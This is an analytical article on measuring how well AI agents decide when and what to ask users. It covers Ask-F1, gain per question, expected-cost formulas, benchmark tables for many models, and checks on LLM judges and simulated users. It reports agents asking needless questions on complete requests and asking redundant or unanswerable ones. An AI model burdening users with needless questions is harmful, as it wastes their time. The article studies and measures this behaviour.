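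In the published household results, F1 and accuracy rank two models in opposite orders. DeepSeek-v3.2 had a higher F1 than GPT-5.1 (0.72 against 0.64) but lower accuracy (64% against 76%). It asked needlessly on 66% of complete tasks, while GPT-5.1 did so on 3%. Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed question does, and neither score accounts for that.

### Ask-F1

The scores above count a run as asking if the agent asks any question, even an absurd one. Ask-F1, which Trinh and colleagues introduced with HiL-Bench, counts individual questions and blockers. Question precision is the share of questions that address a blocker, and blocker recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

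Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of them. Its precision is 4/50 = 8% and its recall is 4/5 = 80%, so

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%.

An ordinary average would have given it 44%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with ten questions would get 53%, and one that needed only four questions would get 89%.

If each hit resolves a new blocker, the score simplifies to 2*h*/(*n* + *b*), with *h* hits, *n* questions and *b* blockers. In the example, that is 8/55. Another question raises the expected score whenever its chance of a hit is more than *h*/(*n* + *b*), or half the current Ask-F1. The agent with 14.5% gains from any question with more than a 7% chance of a hit, while an agent at 60% gains only from questions with more than a 30% chance. So the agent that already asks badly has the most to gain from asking more.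 Neither threshold depends on how long a question takes the user or how much damage a wrong guess would do.

Trinh and colleagues ran four models from early 2026 on HiL-Bench's database and coding tasks, once with all the answers supplied and once with the ask tool.

| Model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, ask tool | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
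| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
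| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

(The paper's text gives 38% and 12% for the best results with the ask tool, where its table has 39.3% and 9.4%.)

All four models lost at least 50 percentage points when they had to find the gaps themselves. The two GPT models asked few questions and missed most blockers. Gemini found nearly as many blockers as Claude on the database tasks but needed about two more questions per task.

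Ask-F1 doesn't predict success very well. On the coding tasks, Claude solved the most and had the lowest Ask-F1. This is partly because each task is meant to be unsolvable until the agent has resolved all of its three to five blockers. If an agent has a 60% chance of resolving each blocker, independently of the others, it will resolve all four in a typical task only 13% of the time, and at least once in three attempts 34% of the time. That is close to what Gemini and Claude achieved on the database tasks. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives less than 1%, but it solved 17.3%. It must have resolved every blocker on some tasks and almost none on others, unless some tasks were solvable without every answer. Average recall doesn't show how the resolved blockers are distributed across tasks, so evaluators should also report the share of runs in which the agent resolved every blocker.

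Newer models do far better. On the leaderboard at Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.3%. These appear to be pass@3 scores with the ask tool for both domains together, and they are about as high as the older models' scores with all the answers supplied. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. The text beside the leaderboard still calls Opus 4.6 the best model, at 24%, so anyone quoting it should check the ranking too. Pass@3 doesn't penalize questions, so the leaders' high scores could come from asking well or just from asking a lot.

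### How Ask-F1 can mislead

If the agent asks about a real gap that HiL-Bench's register doesn't list, the question counts as irrelevant and lowers the agent's precision. An agent that resolves all five blockers and also asks about three real but unregistered gaps would score 77% instead of 100%. This may matter most for the coding tasks, which come from SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu found that many of SWE-Bench Pro's tests require details that the task never states. Choosing tasks that models could solve with full information should have removed many of these tasks, but probably not all.

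The score also discourages agents from combining questions, because a question that covers several blockers gets credit for at most one. An agent that asks about three blockers in one message scores worse than one that interrupts the user three times, though most users would surely prefer the single message.

Under Trinh and colleagues' formula, an agent could inflate its precision by repeating questions. Suppose an agent resolves two of five blockers with ten questions, for an Ask-F1 of 27%. If it then rewords its two successful questions ten times each, 22 of its 30 questions will be relevant, and its score will rise to 52% even though it has learned nothing new. There is no sign of this in the published results. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task with 54.3% precision, so about 2.4 were relevant, which matches the 2.4 blockers it resolved per task. Evaluators can prevent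 this inflation by counting repeated questions as irrelevant.

The largest limitation of Ask-F1 is that it measures asking only on incomplete tasks. A complete task has no blockers, so recall would be zero divided by zero. An agent could therefore have an excellent Ask-F1 on HiL-Bench and still ask needless questions whenever a user's request is clear.

One remedy is to pool the questions from incomplete and complete tasks. Suppose an agent asks four questions on each of 100 incomplete tasks with four blockers, and resolves three blockers per task, for an Ask-F1 of 75%. If it also asks one needless question on each of 100 complete tasks, its pooled precision falls from 75% to 60% and its Ask-F1 to 67%. But the pooled score depends on the mix of tasks, and here it drops only 8 points even though the agent over-asks on every complete task, so reporting the over-asking rate separately is clearer.

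### Gain per question

Gain per question measures how much the answers help. It is the improvement in task score when the agent is allowed to ask questions, divided by the number of questions it asks. Pu and colleagues calculated it for *LHAW*, their collection of requests with details removed.

The gains below are in percentage points of pass@3, compared with runs in which the agent could not ask.

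| Model | Ask rate | Questions per asking run | Pass@3 without asking | Gain from asking | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 1.10 | 47.0% | 31.0 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 1.06 | 46.0% | 26.0 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1.73 | 42.0% | 32.0 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 1.11 | 39.0% | 32.0 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1.05 | 44.0% | 21.0 | 0.15 |
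| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 1.30 | 31.8% | 7.1 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 1.06 | 31.7% | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 1.81 | 33.8% | 6.5 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 1.18 | 29.4% | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 1.09 | 31.8% | 4.2 | 0.10 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 1.89 | 69.0% | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1.18 | 69.0% | 22.0 | 0.08 |
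| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 1.00 | 79.0% | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0.00 | 73.0% | −1.0 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.2 asked in the largest share of runs on all three benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, it gained exactly as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but asked about 2.6 times as many questions, so its gain per question was less than half of Sonnet's. The exception was SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 gained 22 points and had the best gain per question, while the other models hardly asked or gained little from asking.

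The entry for Sonnet on MCP-Atlas shows how the score works. Sonnet asked 186 questions over 300 runs, three for each of 100 incomplete tasks. Its pass@3 rose by 32.0 points, and 32.0/186 = 0.17. (The ask rate beside it looks too high. At 1.11 questions per asking run, 186 questions come from about 167 runs, which is 56% of 300.)

The score divides the gain in percentage points by the total number of questions. The gain stays about the same however many tasks there are, but the number of questions grows with the test, so scores from benchmarks of different sizes can't be compared. If Pu and colleagues had used 200 similar tasks, Sonnet would have asked about 372 questions for the same 32-point gain, and its score would have fallen to 0.09. Running each task six times instead of three would also have doubled the number of questions. Dividing the number of additional tasks solved by the number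 of questions corrects for the number of tasks, as long as the number of attempts per task stays fixed.

The highest score in the table, Gemini 3 Pro's 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, is particularly uncertain. A gain of 4.8 points on 85 tasks is about four tasks. If the agent attempted each task three times, the reported ask rate implies about 49 questions and a score of 0.10. The other scores for TheAgentCompany are also about twice what the ask rates imply, so questions may have been counted over fewer runs there.

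An agent can get a very high gain per question by asking almost nothing. If it asked one question in 300 runs and the answer let it solve one more of the 100 tasks, its gain per question would be 1.0, about four times the best in the table, even though it would leave nearly every other gap in the requests unfilled.

Gain per question is also an average, so it doesn't show how much the next question would add. Pu and colleagues used a note in Sonnet's instructions to vary how available the user appeared to be, and measured the gain in checkpoint score, which gives partial credit. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the increase in gain from the row above by the increase in questions.

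| Note about the user | Questions | Gain in checkpoint score | Average gain per question | Gain per extra question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 | |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The last two steps are noisy, so they are best combined. Going from no note to the waiting user added 80 questions and 2.3 points, or 0.03 points per question. The average for the waiting user is still 0.10 because it includes the more valuable early questions. An evaluator who looked only at the average would think the last 80 questions were about three times as useful as they were. The first two rows have the same average, but the 62 questions between them were well worth asking for anyone who would accept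 an interruption to gain 0.1 points.

The gain may not come from the questions. Gemini 3 Flash never used the ask tool on SWE-Bench Pro, but its checkpoint score was 7.0 points higher in the runs that offered the tool. The other three models gained 4.9 to 8.1 points on the same measure. Chance and the note that came with the tool may each explain much of this. The note warned agents that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. A better baseline would include the tool and the note but have the simulated user reply to every question with "use your best judgment".

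### Charging for questions within each run

Gain per question divides by the number of questions, but an evaluator can also subtract a charge for them. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score each conversation as

reward = success − interaction cost − penalties.

Success is 1 if the agent identifies what the user meant and 0 otherwise. The interaction cost is proportional to the length of the agent's messages, and the penalties cover faults such as asking questions unrelated to the ambiguity or continuing to ask after the answer is clear. Because some requests are harder than others, Ta and colleagues also calculate regret, which is a reference strategy's reward minus the agent's on the same request. The reference strategy has the list of possible meanings and the questions that distinguish them, so even a very good agent's regret may be above zero.

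An agent can lower its interaction cost by asking short questions that need long answers, because the user's words aren't counted. It also loses points when the simulated user answers vaguely or goes off topic, which may not be the agent's fault. Like Ask-F1, this reward can't measure how an agent handles a clear request, because all the requests are ambiguous.

*Ask When It Pays* (2026), which studies agents that search a building for a particular object, uses a multiplicative penalty instead. A successful search counts as exp(−Σ *w*<sub>*t*</sub>*n*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *n*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of questions of type *t* and *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is a fixed weight for that type. With a weight of 0.1, a success after one question counts as 0.90 and a success after five as 0.61. The researchers fix the weights in advance and count repeated questions each time, so agents can't choose how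 much a question lowers their score. But a failed search counts as zero however many questions the agent asked, so an agent that will probably fail can ask as much as it likes, even though those questions burden the user too.

### Total expected cost

All of these scores leave the reader guessing about the price of an error. Expected cost states it. If every asking run contains one question, a useful answer always follows, and every missed question leads to a wrong guess, the average cost per request is

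*E* = *puL* + *c*[*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*].

The first part is the penalty for wrong guesses, and the bracket is the ask rate. Ferrer points out that *p* can be the share that users actually send instead of the share in the test set.

Two results from Vijayvargiya and colleagues' bug reports show how much this can matter. Claude Sonnet 3.5 under the moderate prompt had an over-asking rate of 0.24 and an under-asking rate of 0.09. Claude Sonnet 4 under the strong prompt had 0.03 and 0.18. Sonnet 4 wins on accuracy (89% against 84%), and also on task-level F1 (0.89 against 0.85). If half of requests are incomplete, the expected costs are

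- Sonnet 3.5: 0.5 × 0.09*L* + (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.24)*c* = 0.045*L* + 0.575*c*
- Sonnet 4: 0.5 × 0.18*L* + (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.03)*c* = 0.090*L* + 0.425*c*

Sonnet 3.5 loses less time when 0.045*L* > 0.150*c*, or *L*/*c* > 3.3. If a question takes 3 minutes, Sonnet 3.5 is the better choice when a wrong guess wastes more than 10 minutes, even though Sonnet 4 scores higher on both accuracy and F1.

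If only a tenth of requests are incomplete, the costs are

- Sonnet 3.5: 0.1 × 0.09*L* + (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.24)*c* = 0.009*L* + 0.307*c*
- Sonnet 4: 0.1 × 0.18*L* + (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.03)*c* = 0.018*L* + 0.109*c*

Now Sonnet 3.5 is cheaper only when 0.009*L* > 0.198*c*, or *L*/*c* > 22, because there are far more complete requests on which to ask needlessly. A wrong guess would have to waste more than 66 minutes. For any two agents where the first over-asks more and under-asks less, the first is cheaper when

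*L*/*c* > 1 + [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*o*<sub>1</sub> − *o*<sub>2</sub>)/(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>).

With these two agents, the fraction on the right is 0.21/0.09, or about 2.3. If a quarter of requests are incomplete, the break-even point is 8.

Expected cost also shows whether an agent's judgment is better than a fixed policy. Ferrer recommends dividing expected cost by that of the best fixed policy, which here is the lower of *pL* (never asking) and *c* (always asking). A result above 1 means the user would be better off with the fixed policy. With a 3-minute question and 60 minutes of rework, the costs in minutes per request are as follows.

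| Policy | Half of requests incomplete | A tenth incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| Always ask | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate prompt | 4.4 | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong prompt | 6.7 | 1.41 |

When half of requests are incomplete, always asking has a lower cost than either model, so there is no point in choosing between the models, whose normalized costs are 1.5 and 2.2. When a tenth are incomplete, both models have about half the cost of always asking. The next table shows which of the four policies has the lowest cost at each ratio of error cost to question cost.

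| Cheapest policy | *L*/*c* if half are incomplete | *L*/*c* if a tenth are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | Below 1.0 | Below 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong prompt | 1.0 to 3.3 | 1.3 to 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate prompt | 3.3 to 9.4 | 22 to 77 |
| Always ask | Above 9.4 | Above 77 |

The case for always asking is weaker than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the agent asks about the information that is actually missing and that the tenth unnecessary question annoys the user no more than the first.

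Penalizing each asking run for only one question is also generous. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask, both Sonnet models asked roughly four questions per bug report. If they did so here and each question carried the same penalty, the break-even points, measured in single questions, would rise fourfold, to about 13 and 88. An evaluator with full records can avoid the assumption by adding up the penalties each run actually incurred. Wang and colleagues do this in their model, where a question that the agent withdraws before the person answers incurs only the penalty for the notification.

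Break-even points are sensitive to small errors in the rates. If each rate above comes from about 250 bug reports, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in under-asking runs from 3 to 15 percentage points. That uncertainty alone means the second break-even point, estimated at 22, could be between about 14 and 63. A seller can also openly game expected cost by picking values of *L*, *c* and *p* at which its own agent wins. Publishing the rates guards against this by letting buyers put in their own values.

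### What to report together

A useful report of an agent's asking needs these figures:

- The over-asking and under-asking rates, each with the number of tasks behind it.
- The average number of questions per asking run, separately for complete and incomplete tasks.
- The share of incomplete tasks solved without asking, with asking, and with the complete request.
- For tasks with several blockers, question precision, blocker recall and the share of runs in which the agent resolved every blocker. Ask-F1 follows from the first two.
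- The expected cost for at least two values of *p* and a range of *L*/*c*, next to the costs of never asking and always asking.

A report can omit accuracy and task-level F1, since readers can calculate them from the two error rates and the task counts. Gain per question is worth including only if it measures the gain from additional questions, which requires at least two runs of the same agent at different levels of asking. If a report has room for only one number, normalized expected cost is the best choice, provided the values of *p* and *L*/*c* appear beside it.

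## Judging the questions themselves

An agent can ask a useless question at the right moment. The two error rates don't show this, and Ask-F1's precision shows it only in part.

### What makes a question good

In one of the tasks that Pu and colleagues adapted, the user wants the agent to make a formatted copy of a spreadsheet, with sky-blue header cells and centered text, and to leave the original sheet alone. The incomplete version leaves out the colour and the alignment. A good question about this task meets five criteria:

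- It targets a real gap. "What colour should the header cells be?" does. "May I change the original sheet?" doesn't, because the request already forbids it.
- The user can answer it. Someone who wants sky blue may not know its hex code.
- The agent could not have found the answer itself. It can count the header cells by opening the file.
- It does not bundle several questions. A user who reads "Which colour, which alignment, and is this for print?" may answer only the first part.
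- The answer changes what the agent does. "Who will read the sheet?" may get an interesting reply, but the agent would still have to guess the colour.

### Aiming at the gap

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' questions were about information missing from the request. Nine models carried out 74 tasks on websites, such as comparing products or sending a job offer. A language model played 44 invented people, who put each task in their own words and often left out requirements from the original instruction. It used that instruction to answer the agents' questions.

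Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% targeted a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% concerned no requirement. Agents that asked more questions did not necessarily find more omissions. GPT-6 Astra asked 158 questions, of which 15% (about 24) targeted an omitted requirement, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked 65, of which 42% (about 27) did.

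Some of the questions in the 53% were useful. When users wanted to review an action before it happened, agents asked questions in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm. When users simply told agents to act, the agents asked in 16% of runs. "Shall I send this offer?" concerns a stated requirement, but a user who asked for a review would want to be asked. The share of welcome questions is therefore probably higher than 24%.

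Questions may be poorly aimed partly because noticing that information is missing is easier than identifying what is missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the two skills separately in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using a benchmark called MT-InfoSeek. Each problem hides some facts, and *k* is the size of the smallest set of hidden facts that would settle the answer whatever their values. In a simple example on the project page, the model has to find *F*<sub>3</sub>, given that *F*<sub>3</sub> = 3*C* − *F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> = 25. It still needs *C* and *F*<sub>1</sub>, so *k* is 2.

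On the benchmark's incomplete logic puzzles, models said that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time, though a model that always reported a gap would never make this mistake. They were much worse at judging how much was missing. When *k* was 2 or more, they judged the amount correctly less than half the time, and at *k* = 2 they guessed too low over four times as often as too high.

Naming the missing facts was also hard. When models could pick up to four facts, none chose exactly the right set in more than 40% of puzzles with *k* = 2, or in more than 20% with *k* = 3. This scoring is strict, since a model fails if it picks an unnecessary fact along with the necessary ones. But telling the models *k*, which removes that problem, helped only modestly. The models could solve the puzzles when they had all the missing facts, so their difficulty was with choosing questions rather than with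 logic. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones may do better.

An agent that underestimates how much is missing may ask about one gap, get its answer and start work with two gaps still open.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, found a similar split between spotting ambiguity and resolving it. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 multi-step search questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points. At each point, a search returns several candidates or no valid result, and a clue from the user would resolve the ambiguity.

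Qwen3.6-Max rarely detected these points (F1 of 16%), but 90% of the questions it asked let it move on to the next step. MiniMax-M2.7 detected more (F1 of 40%), but only 61% of its questions let it move on. This difference in question quality seems real, even though Qwen's 90% rests on about 15 questions, which could easily have been the obvious ones. When the prompt warned of possible ambiguity, Qwen asked six times as often and still moved on after 85% of its questions, compared with 67% for MiniMax.

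Better detection alone also did little to improve final answers. Across ten models, the warning raised the average F1 for detection from 45% to 65%, but it raised the share of correct final answers only from 29% to 34%.

### Asking for what the agent could find, and searching for what it can't

Searching before asking avoids needless questions, but an agent can keep searching for something only the user knows. Tao and colleagues sorted agents' behaviour at 146 ambiguous points. Agents that searched and then asked got past the point 93% of the time on average, compared with 57% for those that guessed directly and 52% for those that kept searching and then guessed.

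Tao and colleagues infer that an agent that searches repeatedly has often noticed several candidates but failed to ask about them. That is plausible, but the 5-point gap is weak evidence that the extra searching did harm, since agents may search longest on the hardest questions. The advantage of asking is much larger, and difficulty alone probably can't explain it. However, that advantage depends on a simulated user who always has a clue that settles the answer, and a real person with a vague memory of a film may have nothing to add.

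Vijayvargiya and colleagues examined the opposite habit of asking for things the agent could have found. They used the runs in which agents had to question the simulated user about a shortened bug report, in at most three exchanges. To measure how much an agent learned, the researchers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They compared the embedding *Q* of the agent's information before the exchange with the embedding *P* of its information afterwards:

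distance = 1 − (*P* · *Q*) / (‖*P*‖ ‖*Q*‖).

A larger distance is meant to show that the agent learned more. The distance-per-question column below is calculated from the paper's averages.

| Model | Questions | Distance | Distance per question | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 | 0.179 | 0.030 | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 | 0.171 | 0.042 | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 | 0.136 | 0.036 | 39.6% |
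| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.49 | 0.135 | 0.039 | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 | 0.101 | 0.039 | about 5% |

Qwen asked about 50% more questions than Sonnet 4 (6.02 versus 4.03) and got similar information. The paper also describes this as Sonnet needing 50% fewer questions, but the reduction is about a third. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the difference to when the agents looked at the code. The Sonnet models explored it first and asked about what they couldn't find, while Qwen and DeepSeek-v2 asked straight away, sometimes about details that were already in the code.

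The models asked different kinds of questions. When told that a method failed on byte strings, Sonnet 4 asked which method, and the user could name it. Haiku asked where a class was in the project, which it could have found with a text search. Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the user replied that they didn't have that information. DeepSeek's questions about implementation were often too specific for the user to answer.

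### One question at a time or several at once

Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the runs where agents asked something. The run counts match their tests on MCP-Atlas. The judge could flag several faults in one run:

- "Badly put" covers questions that are vague, bundle several questions together, or offer a yes or no where the agent needs detail.
- "Badly aimed" means that the agent missed a critical gap, concentrated on a less important kind of information or asked for something it could have inferred.
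- "Too many" covers repeated questions, questions about stated information, and three or more questions for little gain.
- "Too few" means that the agent started work too early, asked too little or relied on unchecked assumptions.

| Model | Runs with questions | Badly put | Badly aimed | Too many | Too few | Answer misread | Answer not used properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 63% | 39% | 15% | 25% | 13% | 7% |
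| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 77% | 46% | 22% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 45% | 35% | 8% | 31% | 8% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 52% | 36% | 12% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 97% | 47% | 38% | 21% | 30% | 15% |

A seventh category, bad timing, applied to at most 4% of any model's runs.

The judge called GPT-5.2's questions badly put in 97% of its runs, mostly because of bundling. The rate was 98% in failed runs and about 96% in successful ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 62% and 63%. The rates for successful runs are calculated from the paper's figures for all runs and for failed runs. Since the rates barely differ, this flag is almost no help in predicting whether the task will succeed.

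Bad aim is much more closely tied to failure. It appeared in 60% of GPT-5.2's failed runs and about 35% of its successful ones. For Opus, the figures were 68% and 28%. Asking too few questions shows a similar pattern, though part of that link comes from the judge's definition, which refers to how much of the missing information the agent recovered.

Bundling may have looked harmless because the simulated user was told to answer as many parts of a bundled question as it could. A person in a hurry might answer one part and ignore the rest.

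MT-InfoSeek gives a different reason to ask in turns: each answer can improve the next question. On the logic and gene-regulation problems, models gathered all the necessary facts more often when they spread the same total number of questions over several turns. The exception was school mathematics, where models that could ask for only one quantity per turn often stopped too early and guessed.

The order of questions can matter too. In the benchmark's medical tasks, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate final answers, even when they eventually gathered every fact. A poor first question mattered less on the logic puzzles. For 12 of 14 models, runs with a poor first question and a good second one gathered enough information almost as often (within 5 percentage points) as runs with a good first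 question.

Huang and colleagues give every question in MT-InfoSeek the same weight, so their results leave out the added burden of interrupting someone repeatedly. With 2 minutes for an interruption and 1 for each question, as before, two questions in one message take 4 minutes. Asking them in turn takes 3 minutes, plus another 3 if the second is still needed. If the probability of needing the second is *s*, asking in turn is quicker on average only when 3 + 3*s* < 4, or *s* < 1/3. An agent should therefore bundle independent questions, such as the colour and the alignment in the spreadsheet. It should ask in turn when the first answer will probably make the second question unnecessary or change it.

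### After a well-aimed question

An agent may ask about the missing requirement and still fail to meet it. In PersonaCUABench, agents that asked about an omitted requirement then met it in 10 of 33 cases (30%) on tasks that gathered information and in 14 of 20 (70%) on tasks that carried out an action. Agents given the original, complete instruction met the same information requirements 61% of the time, about twice as often. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 17% to 47% for the information tasks and 48% to 85% for the action tasks. The paper doesn't explain why it counts only these 53 cases, when 24% of 609 questions is about 146.

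In 60% of the runs that scored lower than the same model's run on the original instruction, the main cause was that the agent tried to meet a requirement the user had stated but got it wrong. Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code for the relevant file even after the user had told it which file to edit. It fixed 40% of bugs when it had received the location and 48% when it hadn't, though the two groups of bugs may have differed in difficulty.

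MT-InfoSeek separates getting answers from using them. The researchers gave several models the same finished dialogue from a game of Twenty Questions and asked each to name the hidden object. Some named it much more reliably than others. An evaluator can similarly give a second agent the questions the first agent asked and the answers it received. If the second succeeds where the first failed, the questions were good enough.

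### Checking the judges and scores

Most of these results depend on a language model's judgment of a question, and those judgments have had little checking. Pu and colleagues report no comparison of their fault labels with human judgments. Li and colleagues had two people check some of the labels that GPT-5.6-terra assigned, including whether the user had stated a requirement. On that label, one person agreed with the model for 88% of requirements and the other for 85%. Much of this agreement could be chance, because the model marked 83% of requirements as stated. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.47 and 0.20. An error in this label can cause a well-aimed question to be counted as redundant, or the reverse. Neither person checked how the 609 questions were sorted.

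An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Suppose a hand-labelled sample shows that the judge accepts 80% of well-aimed questions and 10% of the others. If the true share of well-aimed questions is *t*, the judge will accept a share of 0.8*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*). If it accepted 24% of all questions, the true share would be 20%. The people who label the sample shouldn't know whether the task succeeded, because a failure can make any question look bad in hindsight.

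A judge can also be too coarse to be useful. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o write the user's answers to the models' questions and then rate those answers from 1 to 5 for specificity and new information. Every model scored about 4 except Llama, which scored 3.58.

Embedding distance separates the models more finely, but it measures how much the text changed, regardless of how useful the change was. A reply of "CSV" can determine whether the user can open the result yet barely move the embedding, while a long irrelevant reply could move it a lot. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure weighs all information equally. The table gives another reason for doubt, since Llama's questions, which they criticize as too general, gained as much distance each as Haiku's and more than Qwen's. Later questions may add less, which would lower Qwen's average, but then the ratio still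 can't be used to distinguish good questions from early ones.

Expected information gain has better support. It measures how much a question should reduce uncertainty on average. With eight equally likely animals, a yes/no question that splits them four and four removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while one that separates a single animal from the other seven removes only 0.54 bits. In a blind comparison of 200 pairs of questions from Twenty Questions, people preferred the question with the higher normalized score 76.5% of the time, and 86.5% of the time when they were confident. But calculating the score requires a list of possible answers, and it counts information that wouldn't change what the agent does.

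### Users who know too much

The simulated user can distort all of these measures. In Pu and colleagues' standard version, the simulated user receives the complete request, the incomplete request and a list of what was removed, and is told to find what is missing and supply the exact values. An agent could ask "Is there anything else I should know?" and get the answer to a question it never thought of. The version for MCP-Atlas is stricter about what the simulated user may reveal, but that user also receives a list of the removed details.

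In the bug-report experiment, the simulated user knew which files the agent needed to change and had read the developers' discussion of the bug. Few people who report bugs have this information, so asking for the file location looks like a better strategy in the test than it would be in practice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 received the location for only 9% of bugs. It fixed 60% of those bugs and 38% of the rest.

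Simulated users can also make good questions look bad. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details absent from the original instruction. This was partly by design, since they were supposed to answer in character when the instruction didn't settle a point. But 9% of answers contradicted the task, and runs with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other runs in which the agent asked questions. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. When given the original request, the agent didn't ask and passed.

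The same problem complicates an experiment in which Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the reworded requests, the share of runs in which it asked a question rose from 38% to 100%, but average task completion went from 0.43 to 0.42. On 36 action tasks with the original, complete instruction, the share completed fell from 58% to 47%. Five runs went from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. In all five new failures, the simulated user had added a condition that wasn't in the instruction. The experiment is good evidence that forcing questions doesn't guarantee useful ones, but because of these added conditions, it is only weak evidence of how much harm forced questions would do with real users.

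Comparisons with people suggest that simulated users are too easy to work with. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Xuhui Zhou and colleagues in which 451 people replaced the simulated customers in a customer-service benchmark. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. Real people also left out key facts in the Ask2Decide sessions, so an agent tuned on simulated users may never learn to follow up on a partial answer.

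An evaluator can test how much this matters by rerunning a sample of tasks with a simulated user who gives short answers, answers only the first part of a bundled question and doesn't know file names or other technical details. If the ranking of the agents changes, the original ranking depended on how helpful the simulated user was. The evaluator can also give a few dozen of the agents' questions to people who do that kind of work and time their replies. The share of questions they can answer estimates *r*, and the time they take gives the reading and answering part of *c*.

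## Finding out why an agent asks too often or too seldom

An instruction to look for gaps in a request might help an agent that overlooks them, but it would do little for one that notices them and guesses anyway. An agent has to get through four stages to ask well, and each stage has its own test.

| Stage | Sign of a fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Does it notice the gap? | The run never mentions the gap, or mentions one that doesn't exist | Show the agent the request and files, and have it list what is missing |
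| Does it judge the gap important? | It dismisses a serious gap or worries about a trivial one | Have it describe what it would deliver under each reading |
| Does it act on that judgement? | It writes that it lacks information and goes ahead | Compare its verdicts with what it does in ordinary runs |
| Does it use the answer? | It gets the answer and still delivers the wrong thing | Give it a finished exchange that contains the answer |

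Suppose an agent can do all 100 tasks in a set when the requests are complete. When the requests are incomplete, it identifies the missing information in 85 tasks if the evaluator tells it to look, and says in 75 that the missing information would change the result. In ordinary runs, it asks about the missing information in only 30 of those 75 tasks, and succeeds in 26. The largest loss is the 45 tasks where the agent can tell that the missing information matters but doesn't ask, so training it to spot ambiguity would not fix the main problem. The tests of whether the agent can identify missing information and judge its importance also need complete requests as controls.

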